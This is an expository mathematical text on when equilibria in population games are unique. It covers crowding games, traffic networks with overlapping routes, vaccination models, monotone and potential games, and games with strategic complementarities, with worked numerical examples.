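Given two equilibria, there is a resource whose interaction cost rises most (or falls least) from the first to the second. That resource has not become more attractive relative to any other, so it gains no users. All its totals are therefore the same or lower, so its interaction cost cannot have risen. Since no other cost rose more, no resource's cost has risen. The same argument with the equilibria swapped shows that none has fallen. Everyone therefore faces the same costs in both equilibria and, without ties, makes the same choice.

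Dupont and colleagues also show that there can be many equilibria if costs fall with use. In their example, people are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and person t pays t for resource 1 and 1 − t for resource 2, minus the share of the population that uses the same resource. For any s between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for everybody up to s to use resource 1 and everybody else to use resource 2, since person t then pays t − s for resource 1 and s − t for resource 2. In Milchtaich's theorem, groups can react to the crowd in any way but contribute to it in fixed proportions, while in the charging-station theorem, people can contribute in many ways but react alike.

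### Why the state is usually unique too

In the driving game, the many equilibrium states at h = (0.5, 0.5) disappeared when the trip values changed by 0.01. Similarly, Milchtaich proves that large crowding games generically have a unique equilibrium state.

Suppose the groups, their masses and the actions are fixed, and only the payoff functions vary. Two games are close if, on average over the population, their payoff functions differ little at every level of crowding. With finitely many groups, the games with a unique state contain a dense open set. Dense means that every game has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open means that if a game is in the set, so are all games close enough to it. With infinitely many groups, the set is an intersection of countably many dense open sets, which is still dense here. These results don't imply that a randomly chosen game is likely to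 have a unique state, because a dense open set can have a small probability.

The proof counts ties. Let f be the average number of best actions per person at the equilibrium aggregate. Since the aggregate is unique, each game has exactly one value of f. In the driving game:

| h | Share driving | Best actions, group 1 | Best actions, group 2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
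| (0.41, 0.2) | 0.41 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small change in payoffs moves the equilibrium aggregate only slightly, so an action that was strictly worse for a group stays strictly worse. Such a change can therefore break a tie but cannot create one, which means that f can drop suddenly as we vary the game but cannot jump up.

The function f drops suddenly next to every game with more than one equilibrium state. Suppose that x and y are two such states. Follow the straight line from x through y until some group k has nobody left on an action j that it used before. The aggregate is the same all along the line, and every group uses only actions that are best for it at that aggregate, so the end point is an equilibrium too. Action j is still a best action for group k there, although nobody in the group plays it. Now lower group k's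 payoff from j slightly. The end point remains an equilibrium, but j is no longer a best action for group k, so f falls by the group's whole mass, however small the change in payoff.

With finitely many groups, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs lowers f by at least the mass of the smallest group wherever f has a sudden drop nearby. Since f cannot go below 1, finitely many such changes lead to a game where f has no sudden drop, and that game has a unique state. The set is therefore dense. Because f has only finitely many possible values, it is constant around such a game, so nearby games have no sudden drop either and the set is open. For infinitely many groups, Milchtaich uses a general theorem on functions that can drop but not jump up.

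Counting equations gives a rougher version of the same idea. With h = (0.5, 0.5), the single unknown a can satisfy both a = h_1 and a = h_2 only because the two trip values are equal. The same count limits how many groups can be split, as a later section explains. But if a modeller gives two groups the same payoff function for convenience, the theorem does not help, because the tie is part of the model.

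### Routes that share roads

Most trips use several roads, and different routes overlap. If the actions are routes, the payoff from one route also depends on how many people take other routes that share its roads. A route can then get worse even as fewer people choose it, a case the proof above does not allow.

Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs*, construct an example with two groups, of mass 3 and 4, who all travel from O to D. There are two junctions, U and V, on the way. The cost of each road rises with the number x of people on it, and a dash marks a road that is too expensive for the group ever to use:

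| | O–U | O–V | U–V | U–D | V–D | O–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | x | – | x + 18 | – | x | 7x |
| Group 2 | 5x | x | – | x | 5x | x + 10 |

Group 1 can go direct or take the long route O–U–V–D. Group 2 can go direct, via U or via V. In one equilibrium, group 1 takes the long route and group 2 goes direct. In another, group 1 goes direct, and group 2 divides equally between U and V. The costs are as follows, with the routes in use in bold:

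| | Group 1, long | Group 1, direct | Group 2, via U | Group 2, via V | Group 2, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 on the long route | **27** | 28 | 15 | 15 | **14** |
| Group 1 on the direct road | 22 | **21** | **12** | **12** | 13 |

Group 2's route via U costs 15 when nobody takes it and 12 when two units of mass do. The cost is higher when the route is empty because group 1's traffic on its long route then congests the first road of the route via U. Both groups are better off when group 1 takes its direct route, but no one can bring about that change alone.

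The same can happen among travellers with different destinations on an even simpler map. Meunier and Pradeau take three towns, u, v and w, joined by three two-way roads. A mass of 1.5 travels from u to v, a mass of 1 from u to w, and a mass of 1 from w to v. With suitable costs, there is one equilibrium in which everybody takes the direct road and another in which everybody detours through the third town. The three groups' costs are 43, 22 and 22 in the first equilibrium and 51, 29 and 29 in the second. In the second, a traveller who switched to the direct road would face a still higher cost (55, 33 and 33), because other people's detours run along it.

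The shape of the network determines whether such cases are possible. Milchtaich considers networks with one origin and one destination and asks when the traffic on each road is the same in all equilibria, for every choice of strictly increasing cost functions. Parallel roads have this property because they form a large crowding game. The other networks that have it are nearly parallel networks and chains of them placed one after another. A nearly parallel network consists of a single route, or of two separate routes plus any number of parallel paths between the same two points. Every other network contains one of four "forbidden" networks, and for each of these Milchtaich gives costs that produce several equilibria.

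One of the four forbidden networks is an ordinary road layout in which two parallel roads lead to a town, two more lead on from it, and a bypass runs from the start to the end. Without the bypass, the network is allowed, because it is a chain of two parallel networks. In Milchtaich's example, three groups use the network with the bypass, and there is a continuous range of equilibria, from one in which everybody's cost is 18/7 to one in which it is 24/7, a third higher.

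The conditions for uniqueness are stricter when trips run between several pairs of places. On a ring road, where each traveller can go either way round, Meunier and Pradeau find that uniqueness holds for all increasing costs exactly when no stretch of road, in a given direction, belongs to more than two routes. This condition is always met with two origin-destination pairs and never with more than four. For uniqueness to be guaranteed whatever the origins and destinations are, a network can contain no loop through three or more places, which excludes nearly every real road network.

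If a network fails these tests, some cost functions would produce several equilibria on it, but that does not make several equilibria likely. The groups must also react differently to congestion. If their costs on each road differ only by constants, Milchtaich shows that the traffic on every road is unique whatever the network. If the network passes, the earlier result on states applies, and barring coincidences each road carries the same mix of groups in every equilibrium. Structure also matters when a few large players, such as freight companies, each divide their own traffic. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, proves uniqueness for a broad family of constraints on how they may divide it, while general networks can have several equilibria.

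### Vaccination

Vaccination is a crowded action in a less literal sense. As more people get vaccinated, the rest are less likely to catch the disease, so anyone gains less from a vaccine. With one group and two actions, the shortcut above gives a unique equilibrium.

Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, show that this depends on the vaccine. In their model of mpox (formerly called monkeypox), people choose how fast to get vaccinated while the disease circulates at a steady level. Let e be the vaccine's effectiveness, and let x be the rate at which an unvaccinated person catches the disease, divided by the death rate from other causes. Vaccination then lowers a person's lifetime risk of infection by

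e·x / ((1 + x)(1 + (1 − e)x)).

If e = 1, this equals x/(1 + x), which falls as x falls. More vaccination by others always weakens the incentive, so at most one vaccination rate between zero and the maximum leaves people indifferent.

If e is below 1, vaccination reduces risk only a little when x is small, because few people catch the disease, and also when x is very large, because the vaccinated catch it too. For the 85% effectiveness that the model assumes, the reduction is largest at x ≈ 2.6. Without vaccination, x equals R_0 − 1, where R_0 is the number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity. With the base estimate of R_0 ≈ 2.1, x starts at about 1.1. Vaccination lowers x further, which weakens the incentive to vaccinate, so the equilibrium is unique. With R_0 ≈ 4.2, x starts at about 3.2, above the peak. The first vaccinations then make the vaccine more attractive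 to everybody else, which is conformity, and crowding begins only once x falls below 2.6.

Augsburger and colleagues find three equilibria in that case when infection costs about 2.25 times as much as vaccination. The vaccination rate is zero in one and positive in the other two. The lower positive rate is unstable. If vaccination falls slightly below it, the rate declines to zero, and if vaccination rises slightly above it, the rate climbs to the higher equilibrium. Three equilibria occur only in a narrow range of costs. The model treats the population as a single group.

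An earlier model of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic has five. Shim, Meyers and Galvani (2011), in *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest*, divide the United States population by age and let the groups infect one another according to survey data on who meets whom. The groups also differ in prior immunity and in the expected cost of an infection. If the vaccine arrives at the peak of the pandemic, the model gives these rates:

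| Age | Share vaccinated in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0% |
| 5–24 | 63% |
| 25–49 | 91% |
| 50–64 | 87% |
| 65 and over | 0% |

Three of the five groups are split. If the vaccine arrives three weeks later, the only people who still want it are 88% of the 25–49 group and 23% of the 5–24 group. If it arrives three weeks before the peak, 76% of the population gets vaccinated in equilibrium, compared with the 82% that would be best for the population as a whole.

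Milchtaich's theorem does not apply to this game, even if the vaccine were perfect, because a person's risk depends on which age groups are vaccinated and not only on how many people are. Shim and colleagues compute the equilibrium by finding vaccination rates at which both choices give each group the same payoff, which does not rule out other equilibria. The mechanism from the mpox model is probably too weak to create additional equilibria here. It works only when a disease is so widespread that many vaccinated people also catch it, but in the H1N1 model only 41% of the population is infected even without any vaccination. A uniqueness proof would have to account for the full pattern of contacts between the groups.

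## Proving uniqueness from monotone payoffs or a concave potential

The crowding proof needs each action's payoff to depend only on how many people choose that action. When it also matters which groups those people belong to, as with vaccination, or when traffic on one route slows another, we need a condition on all the payoffs together. One such condition is monotone payoffs, which roughly means that actions do not, on balance, become more attractive as more players choose them. Another is a concave potential, a single function of the state whose slopes give every group's payoff differences. Every game with a concave potential is monotone, but many monotone games have no potential.

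### The monotone condition

Hofbauer and Sandholm require that, for any two states x and y,

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0.

The sum has one term for each action of each group: the change in the mass playing the action times the change in its payoff. A term is positive if the action gains players and its payoff rises, or loses players and its payoff falls. The condition allows positive terms as long as the negative ones offset them. In a strictly monotone game, the sum is negative whenever x and y differ. Hofbauer and Sandholm called monotone games "stable games", and Sandholm later renamed them "contractive games".

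A strictly monotone game has only one equilibrium state. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Then (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 because x is an equilibrium, and (x − y)·F(y) ≤ 0 because y is one. The latter is the same as (y − x)·F(y) ≥ 0, and subtracting gives

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≥ 0.

Strict monotonicity rules this out unless x = y. The proof compares only equilibria, so uniqueness still holds if the sum is negative when one equilibrium is paired with any other state.

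Even if monotonicity is not strict, the sum must be zero between any two equilibria. In the driving game with J = −1, let z_1 and z_2 be the changes in the mass of drivers from each group. The payoff from driving changes by −(z_1 + z_2) for everybody, and the payoff from staying at home is always 0, so the sum is −(z_1 + z_2)². This is never positive, so the game is monotone. It is not strictly monotone, because the sum is zero when drivers from one group replace the same number from the other. Since the sum must be zero between equilibria, they all have the same total number of drivers, but they can differ in how many come from each group.

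The equilibria of a monotone game also form a convex set. Let x be an equilibrium and y any other state. Adding (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 to the monotone inequality gives

(y − x)·F(y) ≤ 0.

Conversely, a state x that satisfies this inequality for every y is an equilibrium. Applying the inequality to the state x + ε(y − x), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 by continuity, which is the equilibrium condition. For any fixed y, the inequality is linear in x because F(y) does not depend on x. If two states satisfy it, so does every state on the line between them.

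A monotone game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. The driving game with h = (0.5, 0.5) has a line of equilibria. The conformity version has equilibria only at the shares 0, 0.5 and 1, so it cannot be monotone.

It also follows that a strict equilibrium of a monotone game is its only equilibrium. If there were another, every state on the line between them would be an equilibrium, including states very close to the strict one. But by continuity, everybody in those nearby states still prefers the action they play in the strict equilibrium, so a state in which some people play something else cannot be an equilibrium.

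### Checking small moves

Nobody can compare every pair of states directly. If payoffs are differentiable, it is enough to check small moves. Let z be a list of changes in mass that add up to zero within each group, and let DF(x) be the matrix of derivatives at x, which records how each payoff responds to extra mass on each action. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the game is monotone exactly when

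z·DF(x)z ≤ 0 for every state x and every such z.

Adding up these effects along the straight line from x to y gives the original inequality, and taking y very close to x gives back the derivative form. If the product is negative at every state for every nonzero z, the game is strictly monotone.

The condition requires that when a few members of one group move from action i to action j, the payoff of j rises by no more than the payoff of i. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this "self-defeating externalities". It must hold for every combination of moves by several groups, so checking one move at a time is not enough.

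A version of rock–paper–scissors from Cianfanelli and Como shows that an equilibrium can be unique even when the condition fails. Members of a single group meet at random. An action earns 1 against the action it beats, −1 against the action that beats it, and γ against itself. The wins and losses cancel in the sum, which leaves γ times the sum of the squared changes in mass. The game is therefore strictly monotone if γ is negative, monotone if it is zero, and not monotone if it is positive. Equal shares of the three actions are always an equilibrium. Other equilibria appear only once γ reaches 1, because playing the same action as everybody else is then a best response. For γ between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is therefore unique although the condition fails.

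### Two actions and linear effects

Suppose that every group chooses between actions A and B. Let x_k now be the mass of group k that plays A, and let group k's gain from choosing A over B be

h_k + J_k1·x_1 + J_k2·x_2 + …

J_kl measures how people in group l who play A affect group k's incentive to play A. If J_kl is negative, they make A less attractive to group k.

When the masses on A change by z, the masses on B change by −z, so each group contributes z_k times the change in its gain. The whole sum is z·Jz. It equals half of z·(J + Jᵀ)z, where Jᵀ, the transpose, is J with its rows and columns swapped. The game is therefore strictly monotone exactly when J + Jᵀ is negative definite, which means that z·(J + Jᵀ)z is negative for every z other than zero. For two groups, this amounts to

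J_11 < 0 and 4·J_11·J_22 > (J_12 + J_21)².

With many groups, a cruder check from Hofbauer and Sandholm is often quicker. The game is monotone if each group's effect on itself is negative and at least as large in size as half the sum of the sizes of its effects on the other groups and their effects on it. For example, three groups with own effects of −2 pass if no effect between groups exceeds 1 in size.

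Now take the example of unequal reactions, in which driving pays 0.6 − a to group 1 and 0.9 − 3a to group 2, and the equilibrium is unique. The effects are

| | Effect of group 1's drivers | Effect of group 2's drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **On group 1** | −1 | −1 |
| **On group 2** | −3 | −3 |

The game fails the test because 4·(−1)·(−3) = 12 is less than (−1 − 3)² = 16. It fails, for example, in the direction z = (1, −1/2), scaled down to fit the groups. For every two people in group 1 who start driving, one person in group 2 stops. Traffic then rises by 1/2, which lowers group 1's gain by 1/2 and group 2's gain by 3/2. Group 1 contributes 1 × (−1/2) = −1/2 to the sum and group 2 contributes (−1/2) × (−3/2) = 3/4, for a positive total of 1/4. Group 2's term is positive because its members leave the road as driving gets worse for them, and it outweighs group 1's negative term because they mind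 traffic three times as much.

### Rescaling one group's payoffs

Multiplying all of group 1's payoffs by 3 does not change the equilibria, because people compare payoffs only across their own actions. After the rescaling, both groups react equally to traffic, and the sum becomes −3(z_1 + z_2)², which is never positive. The rescaled game is therefore monotone, though not strictly. Its equilibrium is strict, and a monotone game with a strict equilibrium has no other equilibria.

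Cianfanelli and Como build the rescaling into the condition by putting a positive weight on each group's part of the sum. For two groups with two actions and linear effects, we can work out when suitable weights exist. If r is group 1's weight divided by group 2's, the test becomes

4r·J_11·J_22 > (r·J_12 + J_21)².

If J_12 and J_21 have the same sign, the best choice is r = J_21/J_12, which turns the test into J_11·J_22 > J_12·J_21. If they have opposite signs, r = −J_21/J_12 makes the right-hand side zero. So some weights make the game strictly monotone exactly when J_11 and J_22 are negative and J_11·J_22 > J_12·J_21. In the example both products equal 3, so no weights can make the game more than weakly monotone.

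When no weights work, there may be several equilibria. Suppose that each group has mass 1/2 and a trip value of 0.75, and that drivers lower their own group's gain at a rate of 1 and the other group's at a rate of 2. The product of the own effects is 1 and the product of the cross effects is 4. This game has three equilibria. Either only group 1 drives, only group 2 drives, or half of each group drives.

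Rescaling can also fail to make a game monotone when the equilibrium is unique. If group 1's gain from driving is h_1 − a and group 2's is h_2 − a², an extra driver lowers the two gains in the ratio 1 to 2a, so a weight that balances the groups at one level of traffic is wrong at any other. With two actions, we can avoid this problem because people's choices depend only on whether their gain is positive. If group k's gain falls with traffic and reaches zero at the cut-off c_k, we can replace it by c_k − a without changing anybody's choice, and the new game is monotone.

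With three actions the signs of a few gains no longer settle the matter so easily. Cianfanelli and Como's game from the previous section has a unique equilibrium, yet they show that it fails for every choice of weights by comparing these two states:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State x | all on action 1 | 1/3 on action 2, 2/3 on action 3 |
| State y | 1/3 on action 1, 2/3 on action 2 | all on action 1 |

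From x to y, group 1 shifts away from action 1 while the arrival of group 2 lowers that action's payoff, which adds 2/9 to the sum. Group 2 shifts away from action 2 while the arrival of group 1 lowers that action's payoff, which adds 1/9. Both terms are positive, so the weighted sum is positive for any positive weights.

### Rosen's condition and variational inequalities

The use of such a condition to prove uniqueness in games goes back to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen considers finitely many players, each of whom chooses a point in a convex set, such as a firm choosing how much to produce. A player's payoff is concave in the player's own choice, so each further increase adds less than the one before. Let g(x) list the slopes of all players' payoffs with respect to their own choices. The game is diagonally strictly concave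 if

(y − x)·(g(y) − g(x)) < 0

for any two different combinations of choices x and y, possibly after weighting each player's slopes by a positive number. Rosen proves that such a game has exactly one equilibrium when each player's options do not depend on what the others choose. The proof has the same core as the one for population games, with g in place of F. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, later extended the condition to obtain uniqueness in further concave games.

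Both proofs belong to the theory of variational inequalities, which studies how to find a point x in a convex set such that (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every other point y in the set. This is exactly the equilibrium condition of a population game. Mathematicians in that field already knew versions of the uniqueness and convexity results above. According to Hofbauer and Sandholm, the transport researchers Smith and Dafermos used the same condition around 1980 to study traffic in which drivers on different routes delay one another unequally.

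Rosen's theorem does not carry over directly to population games, because the members of a group choose individually instead of acting as one player. Suppose each member of a group of mass 1 gets 0.4 − a from driving, where a is the mass of drivers, and 0 otherwise. People keep joining the road until a = 0.4. A single player controlling the group would maximise a(0.4 − a) and stop at a = 0.2, because that player would count the delay each extra car causes the others. The slope in Rosen's condition is therefore 0.4 − 2a, while the payoff in the population game is 0.4 − a. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the two frameworks coincide when no group's payoffs depend on the choices of its own members.

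### Testing for a potential

Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, calls a function Φ of the state a potential if, as the state moves in a straight line from y to x, Φ changes at the rate (x − y)·F, where F is the vector of payoffs at the current state. So when a small mass of people in any group moves from action i to action j, Φ changes by that mass times the amount by which j's payoff exceeds i's.

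Only payoff differences within a group matter here. Some earlier definitions instead require the slopes of Φ to equal the payoffs themselves. Under those definitions, a game in which members of one group meet in pairs has a potential only if both partners always receive the same payoff.

A potential exists only if incentives are reciprocal. The effect of some members of group l switching actions on group k's gain from a switch of its own must equal, per unit of mass, the effect of group k's switch on group l's gain from its switch. Cianfanelli and Como state this as an equality between derivatives for all pairs of groups and all pairs of switches. With two actions and linear effects, it reduces to J_kl = J_lk.

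If one group meets in pairs, an equivalent test for a potential compares payoffs around cycles. For any three actions i, j and m, the payoffs of i against j, j against m and m against i must have the same sum as those of j against i, m against j and i against m. In rock–paper–scissors one sum is 3 and the other is −3, so there is no potential. Every game of this kind with only two actions has a potential, because the sums are always equal.

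The unequal-reaction example fails the reciprocity test because J_12 = −1 and J_21 = −3. Tripling group 1's payoffs makes both equal to −3, so the rescaled game has a potential. With two groups, positive weights can make the effects reciprocal whenever J_12 and J_21 have the same sign. With three groups, the effects must also satisfy J_12·J_23·J_31 = J_21·J_32·J_13.

If a potential exists, we can find it by adding up incentives along a straight line from a fixed state y:

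Φ(x) − Φ(y) = ∫ (x − y)·F(y + p(x − y)) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

With two actions and linear reciprocal effects, this gives Φ(x) = h·x + ½ x·Jx. For the driving game with J = −1, it is

Φ = h_1·x_1 + h_2·x_2 − ½(x_1 + x_2)².

### From a concave potential to a unique equilibrium

Every local maximum of a potential Φ is an equilibrium. If x is not an equilibrium, there is some state y with (y − x)·F(x) > 0. This is the derivative of Φ at x in the direction y − x, so Φ initially rises from x toward y and x is not a local maximum.

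The converse needs concavity. A function is concave if its graph never lies below the straight line segment between two of its points, and strictly concave if it lies above that segment everywhere except at the endpoints. At an equilibrium x, the potential Φ does not start to rise in any direction. A concave function that does not start to rise cannot rise later, so x is a global maximum. The equilibria of a game with a concave potential are therefore exactly the maxima of Φ. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, because its value halfway between two maxima would be higher than at either. Φ has at least one maximum because it is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so this method proves existence without Kakutani's theorem.

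With h = (0.4, 0.2), the driving game's potential is largest when a mass of 0.4 from group 1 drives, where it equals 0.08, compared with 0.075 if all of group 1 drove. Everybody's payoff is 0 in this equilibrium. If only a mass of 0.2 from group 1 drove, each driver would get 0.2 and the total payoff would be 0.04, so maximizing the potential does not give the best outcome for the drivers.

This potential is concave but not strictly concave, because exchanging drivers between groups with the same trip value leaves it unchanged. It is strictly concave in the total number of drivers, however, so that total is unique. If two maxima had different totals, the state halfway between them would have a higher potential.

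The same reasoning works on a road network, however much the routes overlap. For identical drivers, Milchtaich gives the potential

Φ = −(the sum over all roads of ∫ c_j(t) dt, with t running from 0 to the traffic on road j),

where c_j(t) is the cost of road j when it carries traffic t. If all costs increase with traffic, Φ is strictly concave in the list of traffic levels, so traffic on every road is unique. Giving groups different constant costs adds only a linear term, which is why differences of that kind never produced several traffic patterns in the previous section. The two-group network of Meunier and Pradeau has several because its groups also differ in how strongly they react to traffic, which breaks reciprocity.

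Without concavity, a potential may have several maxima, and some equilibria may not be maxima. In the conformity game, where driving pays a − 0.5, the potential is (a² − a)/2. Its maxima are at a = 0 and a = 1, where it equals 0, and its minimum is at a = 0.5. All three points are equilibria. Some theories of equilibrium selection use the height of the potential to choose between equilibria.

A small change in payoffs can also eliminate a potential, because a potential requires exact equalities. If two groups have own effects of −2 and cross effects of −1, the game has a strictly concave potential. Changing J_12 to −1.1 eliminates the potential, but the game is still strictly monotone, since 4·(−2)·(−2) = 16 exceeds (−2.1)² = 4.41. Estimated payoffs will rarely satisfy reciprocity exactly, but a modeller may still be able to show that they are monotone.

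### Groups that affect only one another

Strict monotonicity is impossible in games where people meet only members of other populations, as in Nash's mass-action story. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if no group's payoffs depend on its own members' choices and the game is monotone, the sum (y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) is zero for every pair of states.

Suppose that only groups 1 and 2 move. Because neither group's move affects its own payoffs, z·DF(x)z has just two terms. Each is the effect of one group's move on the other group's payoffs, weighted by the other group's move. If group 1 reverses its move and group 2 does not, both terms change sign. Under the monotone condition, the sum is not positive in either case, so it must be zero. The same holds for every pair of groups. When more groups move, z·DF(x)z is the sum over all pairs, so it is also zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof instead extends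 the two-group case to more groups by induction.

In the linear case with two actions, J has zeros on its diagonal because no group affects its own incentive. The game is therefore monotone only if J_kl = −J_lk for every pair of groups, meaning that their effects on each other's incentives are equal in size and opposite in sign. Rescaling payoffs cannot make the game strictly monotone, because the diagonal stays zero. Rosen's theorem also cannot prove that a mixed equilibrium of a finite game is unique, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities.

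Uniqueness may still hold for other reasons. In matching pennies, let x_1 and x_2 be the masses of the two groups that show heads. Group 1's gain from heads is 8x_2 − 2 and group 2's is 2 − 8x_1, so J_12 = 8 and J_21 = −8. The game is therefore monotone, and the sum in the monotonicity condition is always zero. Both groups are indifferent only at x_1 = x_2 = 1/4. Because the equilibrium set is convex, a second equilibrium would make every state between the two an equilibrium. Both groups would be split in those states and therefore indifferent, which is possible only at (1/4, 1/4).

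Strictly monotone games thus require some crowding within groups. Traffic meets this requirement because commuters delay other commuters as well as tourists. A model in which buyers meet only sellers lacks this crowding unless buyers also compete with one another.

### Most monotone games

Jia, Qiu and Peng (2021), in *The Generic Uniqueness and Well-Posedness of Nash Equilibria for Stable Population Games*, show that most monotone games have a unique equilibrium state. "Most" has the same topological meaning as it did for large crowding games. Every monotone game with several equilibria is the limit of a sequence of monotone games that each have only one.

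We can construct such a sequence by subtracting ε·x_ki from the payoff of action i to group k, for a small ε > 0, so that people slightly dislike sharing an action with members of their own group. This subtracts ε times the sum of the squared changes in mass from the monotone sum, which makes any monotone game strictly monotone. In the driving game with h = (0.5, 0.5), the only equilibrium left has half of each group driving, however small ε is.

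Other small changes leave other equilibria. For example, with trip values of 0.51 and 0.49, only group 1 drives. Removing a tie in this way gives a unique prediction, but the prediction depends on which change the modeller makes.

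## Proving uniqueness when people gain from doing what others do

Under conformity, an action's payoff rises as more people choose it, so none of the uniqueness proofs so far applies. Players and payoffs move towards the same actions, which makes the monotone sum positive. Games with conformity can still have only one equilibrium, depending on how strongly people respond to one another compared with how much their preferences differ.

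### Working inwards from both ends

The earlier game with two groups of mass 1/2 now has J = +1, with A as joining a messaging app and B as staying off it. The payoff to a member of group k is h_k + a for joining, where a is the share of the whole population on the app, and 0 for staying off.

If h = (0.1, −0.4), members of group 1 gain from joining even if nobody else does, so all of them join and a is at least 0.5. A member of group 2 then gets at least −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 from joining, so group 2 joins too, and the only equilibrium is a = 1.

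This reasoning is called iterated dominance. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. We delete the dominated actions, then delete any that are dominated in the smaller game, and repeat until no remaining action is dominated.

Suppose there are K groups and two actions, A and B, and no group's gain from choosing A over B falls when more people in any group choose A. A simple procedure then finds an equilibrium. Everybody starts on A, and in each round every group still on A that strictly prefers B moves to B. This never raises the gains from A, so no group that has moved wants to return, though other groups may now want to move too. Every round moves at least one group, so the process stops within K rounds, at a state where nobody wants to switch.

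No equilibrium has more people on A than this one. The groups that leave A in the first round prefer B even when everybody else is on A, so they play B in every equilibrium. The groups that leave in the second round prefer B whenever the first groups are on B, so they also play B in every equilibrium, and so on. By the same argument, starting with everybody on B and moving groups that strictly prefer A gives the equilibrium with the fewest people on A. All other equilibria lie between these two, so the equilibrium is unique exactly when the two are the same.

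Both end points are individually pure, and here they are also group-pure because each round moves whole groups. The argument does not require payoffs to be continuous. Suppose the app is worth 1 to everybody if at least 60% of the population joins and −1 otherwise. The payoff jumps, as it did in the toll game that had no equilibrium, but it jumps up as more people join, and a = 0 and a = 1 are both equilibria.

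Economists call these games supermodular, or games with strategic complementarities. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey the theory. Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that a largest and a smallest equilibrium exist, using Tarski's fixed-point theorem for increasing maps. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that every strategy that survives iterated dominance lies between these two equilibria. So if the equilibrium is unique, it is the only outcome that survives iterated dominance, and people who repeatedly respond to one another's choices reach it from any starting point. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends these bounds to games with a continuum of players and incomplete information.

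The method also works with more than two actions if we can rank them so that moving to a higher action becomes more attractive when anyone else moves up. Each group starts at its highest action and in each round moves down to the highest of its best responses. With K groups and n actions, the process takes at most K(n − 1) rounds.

Now take h = (−0.3, −0.6). Nobody wants to leave the state in which everybody has joined, and nobody wants to leave the state in which nobody has. The runs stop where they start, and there are three more equilibria in between:

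| Share on the app | Group 1 | Group 2 | Payoff from joining, group 1 | Payoff from joining, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 60% join | none | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | all join | none | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | all join | 20% join | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | all join | all join | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The equilibria at 0.3 and 0.6 are tipping points. If the share rises slightly above 0.3, everyone in group 1 wants to join, and if it falls slightly below, nobody in the group does.

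Nobody is worse off in a larger equilibrium than in a smaller one, because the payoff from the app only rises as other people join. Vives and Zhou showed that the equilibria of a supermodular game also form a complete lattice, which means that for any set of equilibria, there is a smallest equilibrium at or above all of them and a largest one at or below all of them. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (Yu, 2024) extends these results and corrects problems in Zhou's proof.

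We can now list every case in which the two-group game has a unique equilibrium. Let group 1 be the keener group, so that h_1 ≥ h_2, and ignore ties.

- Everybody joins if h_1 > 0 and h_2 > −0.5.
- Only group 1 joins if h_1 > 0 and h_2 < −1.
- Nobody joins if h_1 < −0.5 and h_2 < −1.

In each case, at least one group has a dominant action, which iterated dominance needs in order to start. Every two-action game with conformity and a unique equilibrium has such a group, because if no group had a dominant action, "everybody on A" and "everybody on B" would both be equilibria.

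For larger models, researchers run the same procedure on a computer. In *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities*, Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024) study an industry of many firms that affect one another through the market price. They compute a maximal and a minimal equilibrium by iteration and examine how the strength of the interaction affects whether several equilibria appear.

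### When members of a group differ

So far, a whole group has switched at once, which makes the response to other people very sharp. Suppose instead that there is one group of mass 1, and that a person's gain from A over B is

h + J·m + ε,

where m is the share of the group on A and ε is a personal taste that differs from one member to the next. Let G be the distribution function of the tastes and g their density, and suppose that g is positive everywhere and symmetric about zero. People choose A if their gain is positive, so the share on A in equilibrium solves

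m = G(h + J·m).

The right-hand side is continuous and lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there is at least one solution. The slope of the right-hand side in m is J·g(h + J·m). If J times the highest value of g is below 1, the right-hand side always rises more slowly than m and can equal it only once, so the solution is unique. Ties are negligible here, so the assignment is unique too.

The density matters because it measures how many people are close to indifferent. If the share on A rises by 0.01, everybody's gain rises by 0.01·J, which brings over a further 0.01·J·g of the population. If J·g is 0.75, each round brings over three quarters as many people as the last, so an outside change that first moves 1% of people ends up moving about 4%. If J·g is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the share keeps rising until it reaches a region where fewer people are close to indifferent.

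For the standard logistic distribution, G(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the density is G(1 − G), which is at most 1/4. The equilibrium is therefore unique whenever J is below 4. With J = 6 and h = −3, there are three solutions:

| Share on A | Slope J·g |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.39 |

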